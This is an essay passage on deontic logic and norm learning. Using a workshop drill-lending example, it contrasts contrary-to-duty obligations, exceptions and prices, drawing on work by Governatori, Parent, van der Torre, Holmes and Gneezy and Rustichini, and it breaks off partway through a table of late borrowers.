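Governatori and colleagues also consider a stricter version of the second condition, which moves to the next obligation in the chain only if the earlier one was in force. Suppose a safety rule forbids putting a drill with a damaged cable back on the rack, and this rule overrides r ⊗ p. A borrower obeys it and keeps the drill. Under the looser condition she owes £5 because she did not return it, which makes r false. Under the stricter one she owes nothing, because she had no duty to return the drill and so violated nothing. The stricter version is better for a learner that must determine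 whether a payment followed a breach. Governatori and colleagues present both versions without choosing between them.

### Different chains with the same duties

How much of a chain is visible in the duties it produces? Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, shows that for many purposes the ⊗ operator is unnecessary. The translation replaces a chain with a list of ordinary conditionals:

- r ⊗ p ⊗ w becomes O(r) ∧ (¬r → O(p)) ∧ (¬r ∧ ¬p → O(w)).

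Lang proves that, if chains appear only among the assumptions, the translation leads to exactly the same obligations as the original. For example, a town forbids parking downtown at weekends and fines people who do. If someone parks there on a Saturday, a duty to pay the fine follows in both versions. The translation uses a well-understood modal logic, so existing proof methods apply to it.

A chain implies its translation, but the translation doesn't imply the chain, because no axiom derives a chain from obligations. Lang also shows that, under the basic axioms for ⊗, no formula built only from ordinary obligations is equivalent to every chain.

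The translation loses the claim that the payment makes up for the breach. The 2016 system leaves out the rule that automatically merges a duty with whatever follows its violation, and Governatori and colleagues treat compensatory obligations as only one kind of contrary-to-duty obligation. They could therefore write a fine for having a fence as a chain and the white-paint rule as a separate conditional. But Lang finds that restoring a merging rule would not change which obligations follow from a given set of assumptions.

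This limits what a norm learner can find out. Suppose two workshops both require late borrowers to pay £5, but the payment makes up for keeping the tool in only one of them. Borrowers have the same duties in both workshops every evening. If their behaviour depends only on their duties, a learner can't tell the workshops apart from a log of borrowing and paying, however long it is.

Other members' reactions might, though. Only one of the ten late evenings in the log had no payment, so at least five of the six reproaches came on evenings when the borrower paid. If the £5 repairs the breach, the reproaches should mostly come before the payment and stop after it. The totals don't show the order, so a learner would have to look at the individual traces.

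### Deadlines and compliance

Real duties have deadlines, and a learner can't recognise a breach without knowing when the deadline has passed. Governatori and Rotolo add time to their chains in an article for *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), a special issue edited by Robaldo and van der Torre. They distinguish two types of duty that last over a period. One is to do something at least once before a deadline, such as returning a drill by closing time, and a person breaches it only if the deadline passes with the drill still out. The other is to keep something true throughout the period, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days, and a single moment's lapse breaches it. A further type applies at a single instant.

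In their main example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. One customer misses the deadline, doesn't pay the 5%, and eventually pays the full amount with 10% interest. They count this customer as compliant and describe the situation as "not ideal, but still legally acceptable".

The test for compliance adds ⊥, a requirement that nobody can meet, to the end of every chain. If the logic derives ⊥ as an obligation, someone has run out of ways to make amends. Compliance therefore means that every violation has been compensated. A program has to merge its rules before running this test. If the duty to pay and the duty to pay interest are still separate, the program reaches ⊥ at the end of the chain for the duty to pay and reports a customer who has made full amends as non-compliant.

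By this standard, 99 of the workshop's 100 evenings are compliant, the same 99 that satisfy "return the tool or pay". The standard is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know whether anybody still owes anything. It would be a poor goal for the robot, because a robot that aimed only at compliance would have no reason to return the drill rather than pay.

The 2019 article keeps the information the robot needs. Governatori and Rotolo now reject their earlier equivalence between α ⊗ ⊤ and ⊤, where α stands for any chain, because accepting it would mean losing track of violations. If the workshop let late borrowers make amends by doing nothing in particular, keeping a drill too long would have no consequences but would still count as a breach.

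### Returning the drill and paying for not returning it

Under the 2016 semantics, O(r) and O(p) both hold for the borrower after closing time. If the logic also lets obligations combine, so that O(r) and O(p) imply O(r ∧ p), then the borrower ought to both return the drill on time and pay for not having done so, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

In *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues), Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo argue that the two duties can both be in force without a problem, and that the problem comes from joining them into a single duty that nobody could fulfil. A ban on combining duties would also stop a borrower who ought to return the drill and ought to clean it from concluding that she ought to do both. They prefer a condition, which they credit to Parent and van der Torre, that allows two duties to combine only if neither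 depends on a violation of the other.

They check this by looking at the order of the steps in a derivation. On a late evening in the workshop, the steps are:

1. O(r), from the chain r ⊗ p.
2. ¬r, from the facts.
3. O(p), from the chain and steps 1 and 2.

The program can derive O(r ∧ p) only if it reaches O(p) before concluding ¬r. It can't do that here, because the chain yields O(p) only after a violation of r. If another rule required every member to put £5 in the box that day, the program could derive O(r) and O(p) first and add ¬r later. The combined duty would then correctly hold, because the borrower would have owed the £5 even if she had returned the drill.

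An equivalent test is to delete the fact ¬r, along with every rule that could establish it, and see whether O(p) still follows. This also catches indirect dependence, as when keeping a drill puts the borrower on an overdue list and a separate rule requires everyone on the list to pay. It also catches cases where the breach only removes an obstacle, such as a ban on putting money in the box that lapses when a tool is late. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo show that a program can check any particular combination in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rules.

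*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses the facts as a filter instead. It requires the obligations that a program derives from its rules to be consistent with the facts. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it. Given that she hasn't reviewed it, the logic concludes that she ought not to submit it. The duty to review it still holds when no facts are assumed. In the workshop, this filter would give a robot with a late drill a duty to pay but no duty to return the drill on time, so there would be nothing to combine. But the robot would have to set aside the fact that the drill was late and work out its duties again to find out that it had broken a rule.

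## How does a repaired breach differ from an exception?

A borrower who keeps a drill past closing time has broken the rule only if the rule applied to her. If an exception covers her, the primary obligation doesn't apply, so she had no duty to return the drill by then. A borrower who breaches the obligation is still bound by it, and she is in the wrong even while she pays her £5. A program can easily miss this difference, because both readings combine a general rule with a more specific one that covers some of the evenings when the drill isn't returned.

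### Fences inland and by the sea

Prakken and Sergot included both cases in their holiday-cottage regulations. The full set has three rules:

1. No cottage may have a fence.
2. If a cottage does have a fence, the fence must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and rule 3 is an exception. The owner of a fenced cottage by the sea has done nothing wrong, because rule 1 doesn't apply there. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has obeyed rule 2 but is still breaking rule 1.

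Prakken and Sergot used the example against a popular way of solving the contrary-to-duty puzzles. AI researchers had logics for defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them. For example, a program concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws the conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. Some researchers proposed treating a breach the same way. Once there is a fence, rule 2 defeats rule 1, so only rule 2 is left and the two can't produce contradictory duties. Prakken and Sergot object that a program reasoning like this can't express that the inland owner is in breach, and that it treats her white fence just like a fence by the sea.

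Parent and van der Torre explain why a repaired breach is so easy to confuse with an exception. Under a common test, one rule overrides another if the two conflict and the overriding rule applies in narrower circumstances. Rule 2 passes this test because it requires a white fence where rule 1 requires no fence, and it applies only to cottages that have a fence. In the workshop, a rule that a late drill must be kept overnight at the borrower's house would also pass, and would seem to override the rule that the drill must be back on the rack. The £5 rule fails the test only because paying doesn't conflict with returning the drill.

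Parent's 2026 conference paper, *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, uses a third condition from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre. The circumstance that triggers the overriding rule must be compatible with obeying the general rule. Being by the sea can be an exception to rule 1 because a cottage by the sea can still have no fence, but having a fence can't be an exception because it already breaks the rule.

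In the workshop, an urgent job passes this check because borrowers returned the tool on 12 of the 20 evenings when one was under way, while "the tool is still out" fails it. But the check only classifies rules that someone has already written. The other eight evenings had both an urgent job and a missing tool, and a norm learner still has to select which of those two facts belongs in its rule.

### Cancelled and overshadowed duties

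Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, distinguish a duty that another obligation cancels from one that a violation only overshadows. Van der Torre (1997) explains in *Reasoning about Obligations* that an overshadowed duty is still in force, although it no longer guides what the person should do next. The fine that the inland owner still owes is a sign that the duty remains in force. The bird case is different, because if penguins can't fly, it makes no sense to add that this penguin should normally be flying.

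Prakken and Sergot keep violation and defeasibility apart, but van der Torre counts violation as a type of defeasibility, because in both cases a duty that holds in general doesn't carry over to a particular situation.

This similarity is a problem for a learner who relies on the ranking of outcomes. Suppose the workshop has an exception for urgent jobs. The ranking contains no duty to return the tool given an urgent job, because the borrower may keep it. It also contains no duty to return the tool given that it stays out, because the ranking can't express one. A learner therefore can't tell from the ranking whether an exception has cancelled the duty or a breach has overshadowed it. Comparing the general duty O(r) with the fact that the tool is still out doesn't help, because this would count all ten late evenings as breaches, including any that the exception covered.

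Governatori and Rotolo call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception, which seems to put them at odds with Prakken and Sergot. They mean that taking the sanction is an acceptable option, but only as an exception to what the rule primarily requires. But they deny that the secondary obligation cancels or overrides the primary one, and they agree that a norm is still in force when someone violates it.

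Their notation makes the difference clearer than their terminology does. They write an ordinary exception as a pair of rules:

- A ⇒ B
- A, E ⇒ ¬B

Here E is some further circumstance, and the second rule reverses the first. For a contrary-to-duty obligation, the second rule is A, ¬B ⇒ C. It applies when B has failed, and it adds a new requirement, C, without reversing the first rule. So the dispute with Prakken and Sergot is mostly about the word "exception". The word could still mislead a programmer into grouping the £5 rule with the rules that make keeping a tool permissible.

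### A white fence with no explanation

Suppose an inspector knows the regulations and sees a white fence, but doesn't know where the cottage stands. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (Van der Torre and Tan, 1999) discusses a version of this problem in which a cottage next to a cliff must have a white fence, while any other cottage must have no fence or, failing that, a white one. The owner may therefore have obeyed the cliff rule, or may have broken the general rule against fences and then followed the rule that such a fence must be white.

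Their policy is to treat the fence as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the general one, so that criminals have as few opportunities as possible to claim that their behaviour was exceptional and not criminal. This also seems a sensible default for a norm learner, which could otherwise excuse any breach by supposing there was a circumstance it hadn't noticed.

They also give a test for violations, which depends on separating what a person decides from the circumstances of the decision. The owner chooses whether to put up a fence and what colour to paint it, but the cliff is a circumstance. Roughly, there is a violation if a better outcome was available but is now out of reach, and that outcome was at least as normal and had the same circumstances. By this test, a white fence is a violation at an inland cottage, where having no fence would have been better, but not at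 a clifftop cottage, where removing the fence would make things worse.

In the workshop, this means comparing an urgent evening when the borrower kept the tool with one when the borrower returned it. If there is an exception for urgent jobs, returning the tool was no better, so nobody broke the rule. On the two quiet evenings when a borrower kept a tool, returning it would have been better, so there was a breach. The test removes the false alarms that came from comparing O(r) with the facts, but it requires the learner to know which facts count as circumstances.

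The logic behind the test takes a lot of computation. It adds rules one at a time, and a more specific rule counts as an exception only if it is added after the general one. Van der Torre and Tan therefore consider every possible order, so that the result doesn't depend on how the rules were listed. For ten rules, that means about 3.6 million orders.

Exceptions can also lapse. Parent and van der Torre describe a person who sees an unattended child's bike just as an elderly neighbour collapses. Normally the person must not take the bike, but here they ought to take it and ride for help. If they take it and don't go for help, the ban on taking it applies again, which Parent and van der Torre call "reinstatement". The workshop might similarly let a borrower with an urgent job keep the drill, but only to use it. Someone who kept it and then watched television all evening would be in breach,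 but the log would have the same entries as for someone who worked all night: an urgent job and a missing drill.

### When a single ranking forbids every exception

A learner might hope to store general rules, exceptions and secondary obligations together in a single ranking of outcomes. Parent uses an example from the philosopher John Horty to show what goes wrong. Let f stand for eating with your fingers and a for having asparagus for dinner. Etiquette has two rules:

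- O(¬f): you ought not to eat with your fingers.
- O(f|a): if there is asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

The asparagus rule is an ordinary exception, and nobody would take it to mean that asparagus is wrong. But in the standard ranking, the two rules together imply O(¬a), a duty not to have asparagus:

1. Suppose one of the best situations overall includes asparagus.
2. Nobody eats with their fingers in it, because O(¬f) is true and so nobody does so in any of the best situations.
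3. It is also one of the best situations with asparagus, since nothing ranks above it.
4. By O(f|a), people eat with their fingers in all of the best situations with asparagus, which contradicts step 2.
5. So none of the best situations includes asparagus, and O(¬a) is true.

Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". Horty had doubted that anyone could repair the ranking approach, because an asparagus dinner shouldn't make us think about less than ideal situations.

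The workshop's exception is milder, because a borrower with an urgent job may keep the tool but doesn't have to. It still leads to the same result. If one of the best evenings overall had an urgent job, it would also be among the best urgent evenings. All the best urgent evenings would then be as good as the best evenings overall, so the borrower would return the tool on every one of them. Returning it would therefore be a duty on urgent evenings too, which rules out the exception. The ranking can include both the general rule and the exception only if none of the best evenings has an urgent job. A robot using this ranking would conclude that it ought not to have urgent jobs, and might turn down work.

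The inference is sometimes correct. Parent and van der Torre describe a woman who has promised to go to a birthday party but doesn't want to stay. She leaves her coffee machine on at home, then rushes back from the party to prevent a fire. She ought to prevent the fire, but she also ought not to have created the danger. Her duty to prevent the fire conflicts with her promise, and she should have avoided that conflict. A borrower who puts off a job until it becomes urgent, so that he can keep the drill, does something similar. The single ranking is faulty because it treats every asparagus dinner as a conflict that should have been avoided.

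A natural fix is to stop counting the general rule as broken when a more specific rule overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers then ranks equally with eating something else with a fork, and the duty to avoid asparagus disappears. Parent credits this ranking to James Delgrande, but points out that the general rule, O(¬f), disappears too. That rule holds only if nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best situations, and in some of them people now do. Logicians call this the "drowning effect". It makes compliance difficult to check, because a program looking for breaches of the general rule finds no such rule.

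In the workshop, the robot could still have a narrower rule for evenings without an urgent job, but it would have to know that there was no such job to use the rule. If it sees an empty hook and knows nothing about the borrower's evening, it can't conclude, even provisionally, that the tool should have been there.

### Two rankings

Parent's answer is to rank situations twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. Tan and van der Torre (1995) had already proposed separate orderings for ideality and normality in *DefDiode*. Parent's version evaluates O(B|A) by comparing only the most normal situations in which A and B are both true with the most normal ones in which A is true and B is false. Parent reasons that when people state a duty, they usually assume circumstances are as normal as possible.

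For the asparagus example, the program also needs the assumption that there is normally no asparagus, which is not a duty. It evaluates O(¬f) by comparing dinners without asparagus, where eating with your fingers is worse, so the general rule holds. It evaluates O(f|a) by comparing only dinners with asparagus, where eating with your fingers is better. To evaluate O(¬a), it compares a normal dinner eaten with a fork with an asparagus dinner eaten by hand. Neither breaks a rule that applies, so there is no duty to avoid asparagus. Other rules carry over as they should, so if diners ought to put their napkins on their laps, they ought to do so when there is asparagus too.

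Parent's system has obligations but no permissions, so it needs a small adaptation for the workshop. Suppose that permission to keep a tool during an urgent job switches off the duty to return it, as a conflicting obligation would. Under the exception reading, the log then looks like this:

| Evening | Number in the log | Normality | Breach of the return rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, tool returned | 78 | More normal | No |
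| Quiet, tool kept | 2 | More normal | Yes |
| Urgent, tool returned | 12 | Less normal | No |
| Urgent, tool kept | 8 | Less normal | No |

The general duty to return tools holds because returning the tool is the better of the two quiet rows. On urgent evenings there is no such duty, because the last two rows are equally good. There is also no duty to avoid urgent jobs, because an urgent evening without a breach is as good as a quiet one without a breach.

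To store exceptions in this way, a learner therefore needs a list of obligations and permissions, a record of which rules override others, and a list of what is normally the case. It can work out which rules override others from the rules themselves, using the three conditions above. It has to learn what is normal separately, because a list of duties doesn't include facts such as most evenings having no urgent job.

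The program also has to be careful about which regularities it stores. There was an urgent job on eight of the ten evenings when a borrower kept the tool, so the program might reasonably store "when a tool is out, there is normally an urgent job". The most normal evenings with a missing tool would then be urgent ones, on which the borrower did nothing wrong. To evaluate the general rule, the program would compare a quiet evening with the tool returned to an urgent evening with the tool kept. These are equally good, so the duty to return tools would drown again.

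Parent's theorem that general rules don't drown doesn't cover this case, because it requires, roughly, that the most normal situations not all be ones in which people comply. The learner can meet this condition by recording what is normal about circumstances, such as how often people have urgent jobs, but not how normal compliance is. This may be hard for a program that learns everything from behaviour, since how often people comply is the most obvious fact in its log.

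### Paying for something that wasn't wrong

The cottage rules leave it unclear whether a fence by the sea must be white. Taken literally, rule 2 applies to every fence. But if its only purpose is to limit the harm when someone breaks rule 1, it has no purpose by the sea. Similarly, in the workshop, it is unclear whether a borrower who had a good enough reason to keep the drill still owes £5. If she does, a payment doesn't prove there was a breach.

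A Minnesota court faced a similar question in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* had been unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The wind and waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, saving it at the dock owners' expense. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the owners of the dock could have recovered nothing. Two judges dissented, arguing that someone who agrees to let a ship moor at his dock accepts the risk of storms.

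The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin. She breaks a window to get in, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is justified in doing all this but still owes the owner compensation.

A norm learner given only the hiker's trace, a broken window followed by a payment, could easily record a breach and a repair. But the hiker did nothing wrong, and she ought to do the same again if another blizzard trapped her.

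In the 1970s, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe someone's right if you do something they have a right that you not do, and you violate it if you do so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right to his cabin but doesn't violate it. On this view, the owner still has that right during the blizzard, which explains why the hiker owes him something.

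W. D. Ross made much the same point about promises in 1930. Parent and van der Torre report that he thought people who are justified in breaking a promise still recognise a "prima facie" duty to keep it, meaning a duty that holds unless a weightier one outweighs it. Ross added that they also have a duty to make it up somehow to the person they promised. In van der Torre's terms, the duty to keep the promise is cancelled as an actual duty but only overshadowed as a prima facie one. The ban on eating with your fingers, by contrast, is cancelled entirely when asparagus is served, so a guest who picks up a spear owes the host no apology.

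Critics of Thomson's explanation reply that the hiker can owe payment without having infringed a right. Perhaps the owner's right to exclude people never covered someone who would otherwise freeze to death. The hiker would then owe compensation because she saved herself using his property and it would be unfair to leave him with the cost. She would have done no wrong, so the payment would not be reparation.

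International law distinguishes compensation for a wrongful act from compensation for losses caused by an act that wasn't wrongful. The United Nations' articles on state responsibility list circumstances, such as distress and necessity, in which an act that would otherwise breach an obligation isn't wrongful. Article 27 leaves open whether the state must still compensate others for their material losses. According to the commentary, this compensation is separate from reparation for wrongful conduct and covers a narrower range of losses. A state that has acted wrongfully may also have to apologise or give assurances that it won't repeat the act.

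Thomson and her critics disagree about whether any of the original duty remains, but they agree that the hiker acted permissibly. A norm learner can therefore leave their dispute unresolved. It does have to allow for exceptions that require payment, because the workshop log may contain some. Only one of the ten late evenings had no payment, so borrowers paid on at least seven of the eight late evenings with an urgent job. Those payments could be amends for a breach, or they could compensate other members when a borrower was justified in keeping the tool.

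If the robot learns that the payments were amends, it will try to return the drill even when it has an urgent job. If it learns that they were compensation for a justified act, it will keep the drill whenever it needs it for an urgent job, pay £5 each time, and have nothing to apologise for. The reproaches count against the second conclusion, because at least four of them came on urgent evenings, and people don't usually reproach someone they think was justified.

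The blizzard makes it permissible for the hiker to use the cabin. She couldn't have broken in on a sunny afternoon just by leaving enough money on the table. Likewise, payment doesn't make it permissible for a robot to keep the drill, though paying every time may make it look as if the robot is renting it.

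## When is the remedy only a price?

A price is a payment that makes an act permitted. If the robot were really renting the drill, the workshop's rule would instead be O(r ∨ p), which obliges the borrower to return the tool by closing time or put £5 in the box. The borrower would have no separate duty to return it. A learner ends up with this same formula if it ignores the order of the links in the chain r ⊗ p.

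Both readings require someone who keeps a tool to pay. They differ on whether she has done anything wrong:

| | Secondary obligation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Duty before closing time | Return the tool | Return the tool or pay |
| Returned (90 evenings) | No breach | No breach |
| Kept and paid (9 evenings) | Breach, then repair | No breach |
| Kept and unpaid (1 evening) | Breach without repair | Breach |

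The log therefore contains ten breaches under one reading and one under the other.

### Holmes's bad man

In his 1897 address *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that contract law has no room for this distinction. On his account, a contractual duty is only a prediction that a court will make you pay damages if you break the contract. He recommended trying to understand the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of what he does. This man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount.

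Holmes compared someone who wrongfully takes another person's property and can't return it with someone who takes property under a statute that allows it. Both have to pay its fair value and no more, so he asked what the law adds by calling one taking wrong and the other right. He could think of only two further legal consequences, including the rule that a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and he considered both insignificant.

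Shavell (2005), in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?*, points out that Holmes was describing the law, not judging behaviour. Richard Posner (2009), in *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, goes further and treats a contract as an option to perform or pay, so that a breach isn't wrongful.

The standard objection is that Holmes's account erases the difference between a fine and a fee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a fine and a tax can cost someone the same amount, but only the fine involves breaking a rule meant to guide conduct. Hart also noted that inflation can make a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully and come to think of it as a tax.

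Shavell describes a letter to Holmes in which Frederick Pollock, an English jurist, raised another objection. Pollock asked why the law penalises someone who persuades another person to break a contract, if it doesn't care whether people perform or pay. The same test would work in the workshop. The members might well be annoyed with someone who talked a borrower into keeping the drill, but nobody minds if you talk a friend into renting one.

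Holmes made an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court orders someone to do what they promised and can imprison them for refusing. The workshop's equivalent would be members who refused the £5 and went to the borrower's house to collect the drill.

A norm learner that stores only which payments follow which acts has the same information as the bad man. It could predict every £5 payment correctly and still be unable to distinguish a fine from a fee.

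### Why not allow everything and charge for it?

The distinction that Holmes left out also matters in economics. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as what someone pays to do what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden. Living Economics' teaching summary, *Prices and Sanctions?*, adds that a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, while prices cause no such jump. A charge of 50p for every hour the drill is out would rise gradually. The workshop's £5 falls due all at once at closing time, which looks more like a sanction. This is weak evidence, though, because many ordinary fees are also flat.

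The size of the payment is another clue. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that if an act is permitted at a price, the payment should leave the victim no worse off, but if the aim is to deter the act, the payment must exceed the wrongdoer's gain. Suppose that an empty hook costs the other members £5 and that having the drill overnight is worth £8 to the borrower. A £5 payment compensates the members fully and leaves her £3 ahead, which seems to favour the price reading, since deterring her would take more than £8. However, the members may be relying on most people to return tools simply because they ought to, in which case the payment doesn't need to be large enough to deter anyone.

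If a payment can fully compensate the victim, it isn't obvious why anything should be forbidden. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we shouldn't let people cross the boundaries set by others' rights whenever they pay full compensation.

One of his answers was that people would fear having their arms broken even if they were certain of compensation, and those who worried but were never attacked would get nothing for their worry. The workshop has a mild version of this problem. A member who needs the drill at eight in the morning has to plan for it to be missing, even on days when it turns out to be there.

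Nozick also objected to how compensation divides the gains. Full compensation only returns the victim to where she started, so the other person keeps all the benefit. In the example above, the borrower keeps the whole £3. If she had to ask the next user first, they might agree on a price of £6.50, which would share the gain between them. Finally, Nozick thought that a system that allows any crossing as long as compensation is paid uses people as means to other people's ends. He was more willing to accept crossings that nobody fears when getting consent beforehand would be very costly.

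Cooter asks much the same question and gives two economic answers. First, it usually costs less to establish what something is worth through a market than through a court, so someone who wants your golf clubs should have to buy them rather than take them and have a court set the price. Second, some losses, such as the death of a child, can't be compensated.

These arguments are strong for broken arms but much weaker for drills. A workshop could sensibly adopt either rule, so a learner can't tell which one it has adopted by asking which would be reasonable.

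### The late parents of Haifa

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report how many parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any children still there. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four never had one.

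These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4: no fines | Weeks 5–16: fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20: no fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when the centres began to charge for it, and it didn't fall when they stopped.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. The first is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract specified no penalty for lateness, so they may have limited how often they were late in case the centre did something serious, such as expelling the child. The fine suggested that nothing worse was coming. Parents still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become more punctual.

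The second explanation is that the fine changed how parents understood being late. Before the fine, they saw the teacher who stayed late as generous and thought they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a charge, they saw her time as a service they could buy as much of as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why it stayed high after the fine was removed.

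On the first account, the parents could have been Holmes's bad men all along, punctual only because they feared the consequences. On the second, they felt some obligation at first and then lost it. Either way, they ended up treating the payment as a price, even though it was posted on the board as a fine.

Most parents still came on time. The six centres had about 34 children each, so if every child attended five days a week, lateness rose from roughly 5% to 10% of pickups. People can therefore treat a payment as a price and still avoid paying it 90% of the time, because they usually have no use for what it buys. So the workshop's 90 returned tools don't show that its members feel obliged to return tools.

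The study covers one small fine in one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way. They expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to replicate the result with a survey and got the opposite. Fines deterred respondents, who returned to their original behaviour when the fines ended, and there was little sign that fines had displaced social motives. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey isn't a field experiment. The Haifa parents had weeks to find out whether anything worse than a fine would happen to them, and lateness rose over the first three or four. Survey respondents couldn't learn this from experience. Together, the studies suggest that a fine can become a price, but they give little idea of how often it does.

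### Is it wrong to break a contract and pay?

Contracts are a useful test because the law usually lets people who break them pay damages instead of performing. Seligman (2019), in *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach*, describes several scholars who defend this arrangement on moral grounds. They approve of many of the same breaches for different reasons, and those reasons correspond well to three of the four readings.

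Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz think that commercial contracts typically contain a promise to perform or pay. On this reading the payment is a price, because paying is one way of keeping the promise. Jody Kraus thinks that failing to perform is still a wrong, but that the parties have agreed on payment as the moral remedy, which makes it like a secondary obligation.

Shavell's view is closer to an exception. In his example, a seller contracts to clear snow from a driveway. The work is worth $200 to the owner and normally costs the seller $50. If thieves take his equipment, it costs $500. The contract doesn't mention theft, but the two would have agreed to excuse the seller if they had thought of it, so he does nothing immoral by not turning up. If a seller would rather pay the full $200 in damages than do the work, the work must cost him more than $200, so his choice is evidence that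 he would have been excused. This inference fails if damages are too low. If he owes only $125, he might stay at home when the work would cost $150, even though a contract that covered the case would have required him to do it.

Shavell asked 41 ordinary people whether it was ethical for a renovator to break a contract because the price of kitchen equipment had risen. On a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical), the average answer was 2.41 when Shavell didn't mention damages and 3.56 when the renovator compensated the homeowner.

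Wilkinson-Ryan (2009) found in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* that people wanted harsher penalties for breaking a contract to make more money than for breaking one to avoid a loss. They were also harsher on a deliberate breach than on negligence that caused the same loss. According to Seligman's review, participants in this research set damages at 2.19 times the loss on average. Even with that payment, they rated the breach above 5 on a scale where 7 meant extremely immoral.

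In Mittlaender's *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation* (2019), most participants chose "not immoral" over "immoral" when the person who broke the contract paid full compensation, whatever the reason for the breach. They also saw a breach as a wrong in need of redress. These answers are compatible if participants were judging the whole episode, including the payment, when they chose "not immoral". Someone who thinks a renovator had a duty to finish a kitchen, and has now made up for failing to, could reasonably give that answer. So it doesn't show that people regard damages as a price. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to ask about the breach separately from the payment.

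The wording of the contract also matters. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, asked people how much money it would take to make them break a contract. They would do it for less when the contract itself stated the damages than when general contract law determined them.

Seligman extended this by adding an explicit price. He asked 722 people to imagine that they had agreed to sell concert tickets for $200 and then received an offer of $500. In every version, letting down the first buyer would cost them $100. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), their average likelihood of switching buyers was:

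- 2.88 if contract law required them to pay the $100;
- 2.98 if the contract set damages of $100;
- 3.29 if the contract gave them a right to cancel for a $100 fee.

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so stating the damages had no clear effect here, but the right to cancel did. In a second experiment, 243 people imagined owing more on a mortgage than their house was worth. With a standard mortgage, 35% said they were likely to stop paying and hand over the house, compared with 53% when the mortgage included a right to do so.

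The clause turns a remedy into a price, but people's choices didn't depend only on whether it was there. About a third were prepared to walk away without it, and nearly half weren't likely to walk away with it. Real homeowners appear more reluctant still. Seligman cites research finding that only about 5% of households in this position who could afford their payments chose to default. Seiler (2016), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, reports studies in which 80% to 90% of the public considered such defaults immoral.

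### Two attitudes in one log

A norm learner should therefore expect some of the people it watches to treat a remedy as a price, even where the people who made the rule don't. Suppose the workshop's members all intend the £5 as amends, but some borrowers think of it as a fee. These borrowers keep the tool on 30% of the evenings when they have one, as the robot with the price reading did. The others try to return it and fail 4% of the time. If the first group does 23% of the borrowing, we should expect about ten kept tools in 100 evenings, which matches the log.

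About seven of those ten evenings would come from the fee-payers, who do less than a quarter of the borrowing. People who think of a remedy as a price use it more often, so they are overrepresented among what look like repaired breaches. A learner that studied only those evenings to find out what the £5 means would learn the rule mostly from people who disregard it.

The learner could reduce this problem by recording who borrowed the tool each evening and estimating each person's attitude separately from the rule. The totals can't be used for this because they don't identify the borrowers. The onlookers may disagree too. Nobody reproached the borrower on four of the ten late evenings, perhaps because the members present also thought of the £5 as a fee, or perhaps because nobody noticed the empty hook. If the learner assumes that everyone shares one attitude, it may settle on a compromise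 that nobody in the workshop believes in, such as a weak duty that £5 mostly cancels.

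## When was the breach a mistake?

Some of the ten late evenings may have had nothing to do with what the borrower thought of the £5. Someone who forgets about a drill hasn't decided to rent it or to break a rule. The error reading covers evenings like this, but it groups together several different failures that leave the same entries in the log.

### Five late borrowers

Suppose the workshop has no exception for urgent jobs, and five borrowers each fail to bring back a drill by closing time.

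| Case | What happened | What a later payment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She packed the drill with her own tools without noticing | She found it and recognised that it was late |
| Ignorance of the rule | He joined that day and didn't know about closing time | He has since learned the rule |
| Inability | Her van broke down on the way back | She thinks she owes something, even though she couldn't help being late |
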